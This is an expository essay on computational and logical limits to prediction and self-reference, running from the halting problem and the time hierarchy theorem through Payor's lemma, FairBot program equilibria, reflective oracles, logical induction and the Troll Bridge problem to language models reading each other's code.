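Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts has a short proof. Suppose H takes the code of any program P and correctly answers whether P halts when given its own code as input. We can then build a program C that takes a program's code, runs H on it, and loops forever if H answers "halts" but stops if H answers "runs forever". When C is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H answers about it. H is therefore wrong about C, which contradicts our assumption, so H cannot exist.

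This argument is about programs that may run forever, but it also works under a time limit. Let R be a predictor that takes a program's code and has T steps to predict whether the program will output 0 or 1. The contrary program C assembles its own code, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows, runs R on it, and outputs the opposite of R's answer. Suppose T is a million and C needs 1,000 extra steps to assemble its code and reverse the answer. If R answers in time, C finishes within 1,001,000 steps and R is wrong. R can avoid the mistake only by missing its deadline.

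With the clock, however, another program can predict C correctly by running it for 1,001,000 steps and reading its output. The original argument shows that no program can always be right, however long it takes, whereas the version with a clock shows only that R cannot predict C correctly within T steps. A predictor allowed ten million steps could predict C correctly, but it would fail on its own contrary program, which takes slightly more than ten million steps.

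### How much longer prediction takes

The general form of this argument is the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, proved for machines that print endless sequences of binary digits. Rao (2024), in *Lecture 5*, gives a modern version for yes-or-no questions about an input of length n:

**Time hierarchy theorem.** Let r and t be time-constructible functions such that r(n) log r(n) divided by t(n) tends to 0 as n grows. Then some program can answer, within a fixed multiple of t(n) steps, a question that no program can answer within any fixed multiple of r(n) steps.

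For example, programs can answer some questions in about n³ steps but not in about n². A limit t(n) is "time-constructible" if a program can calculate it within about t(n) steps, so that the program can time itself. Familiar limits such as n³ and 2^n are time-constructible. The theorem fails without this condition, as Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin showed by finding strange limits t for which raising the limit to 2^t doesn't let programs answer any new questions.

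The proof uses a contrary program D. Given the code of a program M, D simulates M on that code, stopping after t(n) steps of the simulation. It outputs 1 if M has output 0 by then, and 0 otherwise. Suppose M takes at most a fixed multiple of r(n) steps. If the simulation finishes in time, D and M give different answers on M's code, so M doesn't compute what D computes. The simulation might not finish if M's code is short, but we can lengthen the code with useless lines that don't change what M does until t(n) is large enough for the simulation to finish.

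The factor log r(n) arises because D has to simulate other machines. D is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that stores symbols on tapes. It has a fixed number of tapes but must simulate machines with any number of them. In Hartmanis and Stearns's original theorem, the larger limit had to outgrow the square of the smaller one. A year later, Hennie and Stearns found a way to simulate T steps in a constant multiple of T log T steps. Aalto University's *CS-E4530 Computational Complexity Theory / Lecture 11* points out that a simulation with only a constant overhead would remove the logarithm from the theorem. Such a simulation exists for memory, according to lecture notes from Boston University, so the corresponding theorem has no logarithm.

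The logarithmic factor therefore reflects how well we can simulate programs, and prediction may not require it. For programs that run for a trillion steps, the factor is about 40. Ignoring constants, a method that predicts all such programs must sometimes take about a trillion steps, and simulation never needs more than about 40 trillion.

The theorem concerns only the worst case, and many long-running programs are easy to predict from their code. It doesn't prevent faster hardware from predicting slower hardware either. Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that for any of their machines, another machine does the same work in half the steps by storing two symbols in each square of tape and combining two steps into one.

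### A race between predictor and avoider

Philosophers have used the contrary program's strategy to argue that people are unpredictable. Takács traces the argument to Karl Popper, who in 1950 used Gödel's work to argue that nothing can predict itself. Scriven, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, then imagined someone who mainly wants to avoid being predicted. This avoider repeats the predictor's calculation, learns the prediction and does something else. A predictor that allows for this by reversing its prediction still fails, because the avoider can repeat that step too. Scriven concluded that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even for a predictor with perfect data and reliability.

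Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both do enough calculation to finish. Each has to follow the other's reasoning. If each needs at least one more step than the other, no pair of finite limits is enough for both. For any predictor there could be an avoider with enough computing power to escape, and for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough to succeed. But this doesn't show that there is one avoider who escapes every predictor, which is what Scriven needed.

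Unlimited time doesn't make the premise true. If either side finished, the other could eventually finish too, and then both would have done enough calculation. So if the premise is false, both calculate forever. The contrary program C is in the same position as Scriven's avoider. R can't predict C because C has 1,000 steps more than R, but a predictor with enough additional steps can.

If the predictor announces its prediction, the avoider no longer has to calculate it. A very simple machine can read the prediction and do the opposite, and *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* points out that such a machine can be built even in a deterministic world. No amount of computing power lets a predictor announce a correct prediction to this machine, but a prediction hidden from it until it has acted can still be correct.

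### Predicting one's own decision

When a machine tries to predict itself, the steps it spends on the prediction are also steps of the run it is predicting. Suppose it simulates its own run from the beginning, and each simulated step takes ten real ones. When the machine reaches step 1,000,000, the simulation has reached only step 100,000, so it shows only what the machine has already done. Even a simulation with no overhead could only keep pace with the machine.

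Critch's comparison with Hilbert's Hotel holds for this kind of self-prediction. Memory imposes a similar limit. A machine with 300 bits of memory that can be in any of 2^300 states needs all 300 bits to record its current state, which leaves none for working out the next one. A finite machine therefore cannot fully simulate itself ahead of time, though it may still be able to prove what it will do.

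In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) uses limits like these to explain why people feel free. He assumes that a decision-maker obeys the laws of physics, and that a computer, possibly a quantum one, could in principle simulate those laws. He considers yes-or-no decisions and counts a failure to answer within T steps as "no".

The argument uses a table with a numbered row for each decision-maker and a numbered column for each problem. A program g answers problem k with the opposite of decision-maker k's answer to that problem. If a general method could find every entry within T steps, g could use it to answer within T steps, so g would have its own row. But on the problem with its own number, g would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any general method must sometimes take longer than the decision-makers it predicts. Lloyd ignores the few steps that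 g needs to copy its input and reverse the answer, so strictly the bound is slightly below T.

He concludes that we can't know our decisions before going through the process of making them, and that this creates the impression of free will. His test has four questions:

- Am I a decision-maker?
- Do I decide by a process that a computer could simulate?
- Can I simulate my own behaviour and that of others, at least partly?
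- Can I predict my own decisions?

Anyone who answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will. A thermostat makes decisions but can't model itself. Lloyd thinks a smartphone's operating system could pass, since it manages its own memory and processor time and has to run its algorithms to find out what they will decide. He assumes the phone can get more memory whenever it needs it. With fixed memory, the phone is a finite machine like the thermostat, but with far more states.

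Some of Lloyd's conclusions go further than his proof. He writes that predicting our decisions takes at least as much effort "on average" as making them, but the proof covers only the worst case. One of his own stories describes a decision that was easier to predict than to make. At a restaurant in Santa Fe he would study the menu for a long time, and his wife always knew he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. He also accepts that a fast enough simulation of a brain, or a neuroscientist who monitors it, could reveal a decision before the person knows it.

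The step from unpredictability to a feeling of freedom is also doubtful. Someone who multiplies two ten-digit numbers by hand doesn't know the result until the end, but doesn't feel free to choose it.

### A logic for a finite universe

The time hierarchy theorem is about programs with limited running time, but it still covers infinitely many programs and inputs. In 2014 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed doing without infinite sets. His paper *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* starts from Lloyd's estimate that the universe can hold at most 10^120 bits of information, or 10^90 without gravitational degrees of freedom. His agents have finitely many possible actions and observations, act for a finite number of steps, and take probabilities and utilities from a finite list of values.

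Hibbard describes the theory of such agents and their environments as decidable, consistent and complete. Suppose a machine has only three states, a, b and c. "Every state leads to a safe state" then means "a leads to a safe state, and b does, and c does". "Some state leads to a safe state" means the same with "or" in place of "and". Replacing every "all" and "some" in this way turns any sentence about the machine into a finite combination of simple claims that a program can look up, so the theory is decidable. Either the sentence or its negation is true, so the theory is complete, and they are never both true, so it is consistent.

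Halting is also decidable for a machine with finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory, including its record of where it is in its program, has 2^m possible states. If it takes 2^m steps without halting, it must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims that every truly autonomous system has undecidable behaviour, but the paper also includes a lemma that machines with finite memory have decidable behaviour.

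None of this contradicts Gödel's theorem, which is about theories with enough arithmetic to describe proofs of every length. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) points out that a theory about a finite domain has code numbers for only finitely many proofs, so it can't state its own consistency. He suggests that agents could use such a theory to avoid the problems that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff derived from Löb's theorem.

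An agent inside the universe can rarely check every case. A machine with 300 bits of memory, about enough for 37 characters of text, has roughly 2 × 10^90 states. If the universe holds 10^90 bits, it can't store one bit for each state, so nobody could write a sentence that lists them all. With the higher limit of 10^120 bits, the same problem arises at 399 bits of memory.

Deciding whether the machine halts takes much less memory, because a checker can simulate it and count the steps. But simulating 2 × 10^90 steps would take more than 10^64 years at 10^18 steps per second. The checker also needs about 300 bits for the machine's state and another 300 for the counter, so the machine couldn't use this method on itself.

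An agent can save time by using the quantifiers "all" and "some" and looking for short general proofs instead of checking every case, but then proof length matters again. A match between two copies of FairBot_k is finite, so checking every case would in principle settle it, but the copies cooperate because the bounded Löb theorem provides a short proof. This Löbian effect can therefore occur in a universe without infinite sets.

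The problem of trusting a successor also remains in another form. If an agent can't express "whatever my successor proves is true", it can't use that principle to approve the successor. It could instead check what the successor would do in every possible history, but even with two possible observations at each step, there are about 2 × 10^90 histories after 300 steps, which is too many to check.

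Hibbard thinks inaccurate models and limits on memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents than logical problems are. An agent can't use its present resources to calculate everything it would do with greater resources, and its environment keeps changing while it tries. His proposed agent instead learns from its own history how its actions, including those that increase its resources, affect its later results. He compares this with chess programs, whose playing strength is roughly related to how many moves ahead they search. Designers can use that relation to estimate an improved program's strength before they build it.

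### Limits that do not depend on time

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) derives limits on prediction that don't depend on computing power. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. Wolpert describes a device by two functions of the history u in U, its setup X(u) and its conclusion Y(u), which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no".

Let Γ(u) be the quantity we want to know, such as tomorrow's temperature in a certain city. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value of Γ, there is a setup that makes it answer "does Γ have this value?" correctly. The answer must be correct in every history in which the device has that setup.

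No device can infer everything. Let Γ be the opposite of the device's conclusion, so that Γ(u) = −Y(u), and suppose the device is asked whether Γ is 1. If it concludes "yes", Γ is −1 and the right answer is "no". If it concludes "no", Γ is 1 and the right answer is "yes". Similarly, a person who may only answer yes or no cannot correctly answer the question "Will you answer no to this question?"

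Suppose a device in a deterministic universe displays a yes-or-no answer at noon to a question about the state of the universe at midnight. Let H be the set of midnight states that follow from the noon states in which the display shows "yes". If the question is "Will the universe be outside H at midnight?", the device is always wrong, even with unlimited time before noon or the ability to solve the halting problem. Wolpert's proof doesn't depend on the order of events, so it also applies to devices that observe the present or record the past.

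His theorem about pairs of devices resembles the race between predictor and avoider. He calls two devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other, and proves that two such devices can't both infer each other. If they could, the first would have a setup that always makes its conclusion match the second's, and the second would have a setup that always makes its conclusion the opposite of the first's. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur in the same history, where the conclusions would have to both match and differ.

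Pierre-Simon Laplace claimed that an intellect with complete knowledge of the present could predict the whole future. Wolpert writes that his results prove Laplace wrong only "in a limited sense". His definition of inference is strict, because a device fails if it can't be set up to answer even one of the questions correctly in every case. Wolpert accepts that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, because we usually want to know about particular quantities. An astronomer's computer, for example, doesn't need to predict its own output to predict an eclipse. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity there is a possible device that infers it. If one device can't infer a quantity, another may be able to.

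Wolpert's proof that a device can't infer the opposite of its own conclusion doesn't depend on infinity. It works even if the universe has only two possible histories, one in which the device answers "yes" and one in which it answers "no".

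## Reasoning about oneself without Löb's theorem

Wolpert's limits on inference don't depend on infinity. Conversely, some reasoners with unlimited computation avoid the usual paradoxes by reasoning about themselves differently.

### Payor's lemma

Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that Löb's theorem can be proved without the self-referential sentence ψ, by a proof that refers to itself as a whole. James Payor found a related result that doesn't need ψ either. Critch used it in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) to show that a group of programs can cooperate.

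**Payor's lemma.** If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, explains it with a group of people, where x is "everyone in the group cooperates". He calls the group trustworthy if □x → x, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's hypothesis is then that the group will cooperate if it verifies that it is trustworthy. Every line of the proof is a theorem of T:

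1. x → (□x → x), which holds for any x. A group that cooperates is trustworthy.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by hypothesis.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3. The group is trustworthy.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by D1. The group verifies that it is trustworthy.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither the diagonal lemma nor D3, the condition that T proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provably provable. Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so Payor's lemma assumes at least as much as Löb's theorem does, but its proof is much shorter.

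The lemma applies if the programs follow a suitable rule. Suppose three programs each search for proofs in their own extensions of PA. Let x mean that all three cooperate, and let □x mean that all three theories prove x. Each program cooperates if it proves □x → x, that is, "if we can all prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". If all three prove this, everyone cooperates, so □(□x → x) → x. By Payor's lemma, x is provable, and the three cooperate. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this argument, compared with about 18 for one that first proves Löb's theorem.

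The proof still uses self-reference. The sentence x describes what the programs do, and each program's code mentions x, so the code has to refer to itself, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows. However, the proof doesn't need a second self-referential sentence.

The rule doesn't produce a new kind of cooperator either, at least for two programs with unlimited proofs. Let a be "A cooperates" and b be "B cooperates", and let A follow the rule a ↔ □(□a → b). A comment under Critch's post shows that A behaves exactly like FairBot:

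- If T proves b, it also proves □a → b, so A cooperates.
- If A cooperates, it has found a proof of □a → b. T can verify that A found it, so T proves a and therefore □a. From these T proves b.

So a ↔ □b, which is FairBot's definition. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that several definitions of fairness have turned out to be equivalent in this way. If T is sound, A can't be exploited.

### Payor's lemma with proof limits

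When a reader asked about a bounded version, Critch replied that, roughly, if there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that if x has a short proof, then x", then x has a proof of medium length. He added that he hadn't yet worked out the lengths precisely.

The rules for bounded boxes already give a version of this. Suppose T proves, for every k,

□_{f(k)} (□_{g(k)} x(k) → x(k)) → x(k).

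Line 2 becomes □_{g(k)} x(k) → □_{g(k)+O(lg k)} (□_{g(k)} x(k) → x(k)). Line 4 then follows for large k if f(k) exceeds g(k) by enough to cover the O(lg k) symbols. Line 4 has one general proof, so proving it for a particular k takes only O(lg k) symbols, which also fits within f(k). So x(k) is true for all large k.

The argument doesn't use D3, so E, the overhead of checking proofs, doesn't affect the threshold. In the earlier illustration for FairBot, changing E from 10a to a^16 raised the threshold to about 7 × 10^100. Here, with f(k) = k, g(k) = k/2 and the same assumed core proof of a million symbols, a k of about four million is enough for any E.

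However, a program with these limits can be exploited. It can sometimes prove that its own cooperation has no proof within the limit, whereas a program with unlimited proofs can't prove that its cooperation is unprovable. Suppose A cooperates if it proves, in at most f symbols, "if my cooperation has a proof of at most g symbols, my opponent cooperates". Let f be large enough that a proof in T of at most f symbols can check every string of up to g symbols.

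When A plays against DefectBot, there is no proof of g symbols or fewer that A cooperates. If there were one, A would cooperate, and a sound theory would have proved that DefectBot cooperates too, which is false. A can confirm that no such proof exists by checking every string of up to g symbols. The condition in A's sentence is then false, which makes the whole sentence true, so A cooperates with DefectBot.

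Another comment under Critch's post contains a way around this. The program searches through longer and longer proofs, up to length k. At length i, it looks for a proof that if its own cooperation has a proof of i + C symbols, where C is a constant, then its opponent cooperates. The idea is that once the program has found such a proof, C more symbols are enough to prove that it cooperates. The condition is then true, so if the theory is sound, the opponent cooperates.

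A constant may be too small, because verifying a proof of i symbols can take E(i) symbols. Replacing i + C with E(i) plus a small allowance solves this. Two such programs still cooperate when k is large, because the proof each needs is short and they find it while i is small and E(i) is still far below k. The commenter also claims that the program cooperates with a bounded FairBot, but doesn't write out the proof.

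### Probabilities instead of proofs

Payor's lemma may also suit reasoners that are never certain. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski (2025) reads Löb's theorem as making trust equivalent to belief, since T proves x whenever it proves that its belief in x is reliable. This equivalence fails for probabilities, because a forecaster can be confident that her estimate for rain is accurate while giving rain a probability of 10%. Demski also considers cooperation based on Löb's theorem fragile, because it can depend on which of two trustworthy proof systems a program uses.

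Let □_p x now mean that a reasoner gives x a probability greater than p. D2 fails for this box. Suppose A and "if A then B" each have probability 0.91. B may then have a probability of only 0.82, so □_0.9 can hold for the first two and not for B. Löb's proof needs D2 in full, but line 2 of Payor's proof needs only that B is at least as probable as A whenever T proves "if A then B".

Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, argues that the rules required by the new proof hold in a logic devised by Paul Christiano and others, whose sentences can refer to their own probabilities. The members of a group could then have different thresholds and would all cooperate once the evidence of trustworthiness exceeded the highest one.

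Demski objected in the comments that Kumar's argument equates having probability 1 with being provable. The two differ for a sentence L equivalent to "L has a probability below 1". If L's probability were below 1, the logic would give probability 1 to the statement that it is below 1. L is equivalent to that statement, so it would also have probability 1, which is a contradiction. L therefore has probability 1, which makes it false, so a sound theory doesn't prove it. Kumar later added a note that the post's framing was confused, but stood by some of its intuitions.

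Payor's rule also assumes that everyone already agrees on what counts as cooperation, and Demski has not found a general way to choose actions from the rule when the reasoners use probabilities.

### Simulating the opponent

A FairBot that simulated its opponent instead of searching for proofs would run forever against a copy of itself. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move.

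When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1. The innermost program cooperates, and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate, however small ε is. The argument uses neither proof search nor any version of Löb's theorem. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

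Each simulation in Oesterheld's program draws its own random numbers, so the simulated run is shorter than the program's own run and different from it. The program therefore doesn't have to simulate its own run, which would be impossible.

The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.05 this is 19, so each player's answer takes an average of 20 runs, counting the first. Limiting the number of nested simulations makes cooperation less likely, but even a low limit doesn't rule it out. Suppose the innermost program defects when the chain reaches the limit, and the others copy it. A player then cooperates about 99.4% of the time with a limit of 100, and about 43% of the time with a limit of ten.

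The default action matters, as it did for FairBot. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for one second, copies its move, and defects if time runs out. BudgetBot can cooperate with an ε-grounded FairBot, but it may defect because the simulation takes too long.

A smaller ε increases the running time but reduces the opportunity for exploitation. With the payoffs used earlier, DefectBot earns 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. For ε = 0.05 this is 1.1, below the 2 it could earn by cooperating. Defection is the better reply only if ε is above one half.

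Filan (2026), interviewing Oesterheld in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, calls the long chain of simulations a little wasteful, since the length of a Löbian proof doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld agrees, and suggests that a clever compiler could skip the simulations by recognising that two such programs will cooperate. The compiler would then be proving something about the programs, although only in a few special cases. Simulation has an advantage when the opponent is hard to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, which a program could run even if it couldn't prove anything about the network's output.

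The ε-grounded FairBot and the proof-based FairBot also cooperate with each other, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows. Let a be the statement "the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates". If a is provable, the proof-based FairBot cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates whether it copies the proof-based FairBot or takes its random exit. So □a → a, and by Löb's theorem a is provable.

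CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem against an ε-grounded FairBot. It has to prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and this follows directly from FairBot's code. PrudentBot needs a small change, because an ε-grounded FairBot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot has to accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with high probability.

Another way to stop the regress resembles Payor's rule. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* considers a program that edits its opponent's code so that every simulation of the program itself returns "cooperate". The program cooperates if the edited opponent can't defect. This works against the ε-grounded FairBot, which cooperates in both of its branches after the edit. But two such programs defect against each other, because they analyse code instead of running it and so contain no simulation for the edit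 to replace.

### More than two players

With three players, each program may have to simulate two opponents. The chain of simulations then becomes a tree in which each program starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, or 1.9 if ε = 0.05. A program stops if it exits without simulating or if both of its simulations stop, so the probability q that the tree ever stops satisfies q = ε + (1 − ε)q². For ε = 0.05, q is about 5%, so the game will probably never end.

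Simulating one randomly chosen opponent keeps the chain finite but may hide who is at fault. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each gain by defecting, and player 1 can punish either of them. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it doesn't know whom to punish, because player 2 may have defected only because it had simulated player 3 defecting.

Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can read. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε and treats this count, T, as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated game. If T is zero, it moves at once. Otherwise it simulates every player in each earlier round by removing numbers from the front of the sequence. The simulated programs get smaller counts, so the nesting is never more than T deep. Each program then responds to the whole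 history of moves.

The programs halt with probability 1, but the recursion can require a lot of computation. With three players and no stored results, a count of T leads to 4^T program runs, or about 275 billion for T = 19. If the simulator stores each result for reuse, 57 simulations are enough.

If these programs share random numbers, they can support any achievable payoffs that give each player strictly more than the others could hold them to. This nearly matches what programs that compare source code can do, and it doesn't require everyone to submit particular text. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation can't support every such outcome without shared random numbers. It still can in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the example with two possible defectors.

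### Oracles that may answer at random

Random choices can also help machines with unlimited computation. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano describe an oracle that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must follow two rules:

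- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is always "yes".
- If M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the answer is always "no".

The oracle may answer at random in the remaining cases, where M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, or where M might not halt and neither rule applies.

The contrary program C queries the oracle about whether C itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. C outputs 0 if the oracle returns "yes" and 1 if it returns "no". Let q be the probability that the oracle returns "yes". Then C outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

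If q were below one half, C would output 1 more than half the time, and the first rule would require q to be 1. If q were above one half, C would output 0 more than half the time, and the second rule would require q to be 0. So q must be exactly one half. C then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither rule applies and the oracle may answer at random. If C queries the oracle about a probability of 0.3 instead, the oracle must answer "yes" 70% of the time.

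Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle follows both rules for all programs at once. No ordinary program can compute such an oracle, because it would have to answer even for programs that never halt, while always distinguishing those that output 1 from those that output 0. But for a finite list of programs with a time limit, finding suitable answers is a finite problem, much like finding a Nash equilibrium. With or without a limit on computation, the answers must be allowed to be random to avoid the paradox.

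The two rules don't always determine a single answer. Suppose two programs each use the oracle to cooperate with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent with the rules. Filan remarks that a program that copies its opponent could work with a reflective oracle, "depending on the reflective oracle". If each program instead cooperates outright with probability ε > 0 and copies the other the rest of the time, their probabilities of cooperating, a and b, satisfy a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)a. The only solution is a = b = 1, so both always cooperate.

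But consistency alone doesn't lead to cooperation. If two agents use the oracle to predict each other and then choose the best reply, they reach a Nash equilibrium, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means that both defect.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

Unlike reflective oracles, logical inductors can be computed. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a process that sets prices for mathematical sentences every day, without end. Each price is between 0 and 1 and serves as a probability. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A separate program keeps proving theorems, which gradually settles which shares are worth something.

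The main condition on the prices is that no trader with a strategy that runs in polynomial time may make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. To meet it, the process simulates a growing list of traders and sets prices at which their combined orders make almost no profit. Such prices exist because Garrabrant and colleagues require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices.

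For each day n, let χ_n be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.5". If these prices stayed at 0.4, all the sentences would be true, and a trader could keep paying 0.4 for sentences that would later be worth 1. If the prices stayed at 0.6, all the sentences would be false, and a trader could profit by selling them. So the price of χ_n approaches 0.5 as n grows.

Each χ_n is still either true or false, since the process computes an exact price. But a trader can't buy a full share at 0.4999 and nothing at 0.5, because its orders have to change continuously with the price. The remaining differences are too small to exploit. A reflective oracle reaches a probability of one half by answering at random, while a logical inductor reaches it because it can barely predict which side of 0.5 its own price will fall on.

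Logical inductors also trust their later prices. Roughly, given that the price of a sentence will be above 0.9 on a specified later day, today's price for the sentence is at least about 0.9. Otherwise a trader could keep buying such bets at a low price and selling them once the price had risen. By Löb's theorem, a consistent theory can't trust all its own proofs in the corresponding way, but an inductor can trust its later prices because this trust is approximate and concerns probabilities.

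The same approach gives confidence in consistency up to a given length. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability an inductor assigns on day n to "PA has no contradiction of length f(n) or less" approaches 1. The same is true for any other consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, such as PA+1. If Pudlák's stronger conjecture is correct, PA has no polynomial-length proofs of these statements about PA+1. An inductor doesn't need such proofs, because it can generalise from the absence of contradictions so far. But the probability it assigns to the full consistency of PA settles below 1.

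These guarantees apply only in the long run. They don't give a day by which the prices will be good, and the process is far too slow for practical use.

### The troll bridge

Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't always avoid Löb's theorem. Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes an agent deciding whether to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. But if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

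PA is consistent, so the agent could safely cross. Suppose it crosses exactly when PA proves "if I cross, I get 10". We can reason inside PA about what would happen if PA also proved "if I cross, I get −10" and the agent crossed anyway:

1. The agent crossed, so PA proves "if I cross, I get 10".
2. PA proves both conditionals, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA can verify the proof that made the agent cross, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
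4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent doesn't cross.

A proof limit helps the agent cross only if the troll has a much tighter one. Suppose the agent searches proofs of up to k symbols, and the troll blows up the bridge if PA proves a contradiction in at most K symbols. If K is comfortably larger than E(k) + 3k/2, the agent doesn't cross for any large k, by the bounded Löb theorem. If K is small enough that PA can prove Con_PA(K) in a little less than k symbols, the agent finds that proof and crosses.

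Demski extends the argument to agents that use probabilities. He assumes that the agent is certain of whatever PA proves, and that it judges an action by the expected payoff conditional on taking it. If PA proved that crossing leads to −10, the agent would expect −10 from crossing. It would then cross only if its reasoning were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore again proves that crossing leads to −10.

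A logical inductor becomes nearly certain of everything PA proves, so an agent that relies on the inductor's conditional probabilities could have similar trouble. Whether it does would depend on how the agent estimates the payoff of an action it almost never takes. As with spurious proofs, the agent misinterprets "if". It treats the supposition that it crosses as evidence that its own reasoning has broken down, when it wants to know what crossing would cause.

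### Neural networks that read code

After proving the bounded theorem, Critch suspected that the effect isn't limited to logic. *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* suggests that Löb's theorem may be one case of a general way of finding fixed points, which could appear "even in neural networks" designed for abstract reasoning. He concedes that this is much harder to state precisely. The counterpart might be a network that comes to expect an outcome because it recognises that expecting it would bring it about.

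Language models can now write programs and read each other's, which makes the suspicion easier to investigate. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have a language model repeatedly rewrite one player's program in response to the other players' code, using feedback on the player's payoffs and on whether the new program runs. They report that the method solves several simple coordination games and a cooperative grid-world task. They credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with the first such work, which evaluated how language models play games when they can see each other's source code.

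Neither experiment tests Critch's suspicion. Lin and colleagues keep the other players' code fixed while the model improves its reply, so players can learn to cooperate by trial and error. A language model's training data may also include discussions of FairBot, in which case the model could be repeating the published answer.

A better test could use the contrast between FairBot and CupodBot. An experimenter could tell two copies of a model to cooperate only if they are confident that the other will cooperate, and tell another two copies to defect only if they are confident that the other will defect. A Löbian effect should make the first pair cooperate and the second pair defect. Models that cannot resolve the regress would fall back on their defaults, so the first pair would defect and the second would cooperate. Models that just choose the better outcome would cooperate in both cases.
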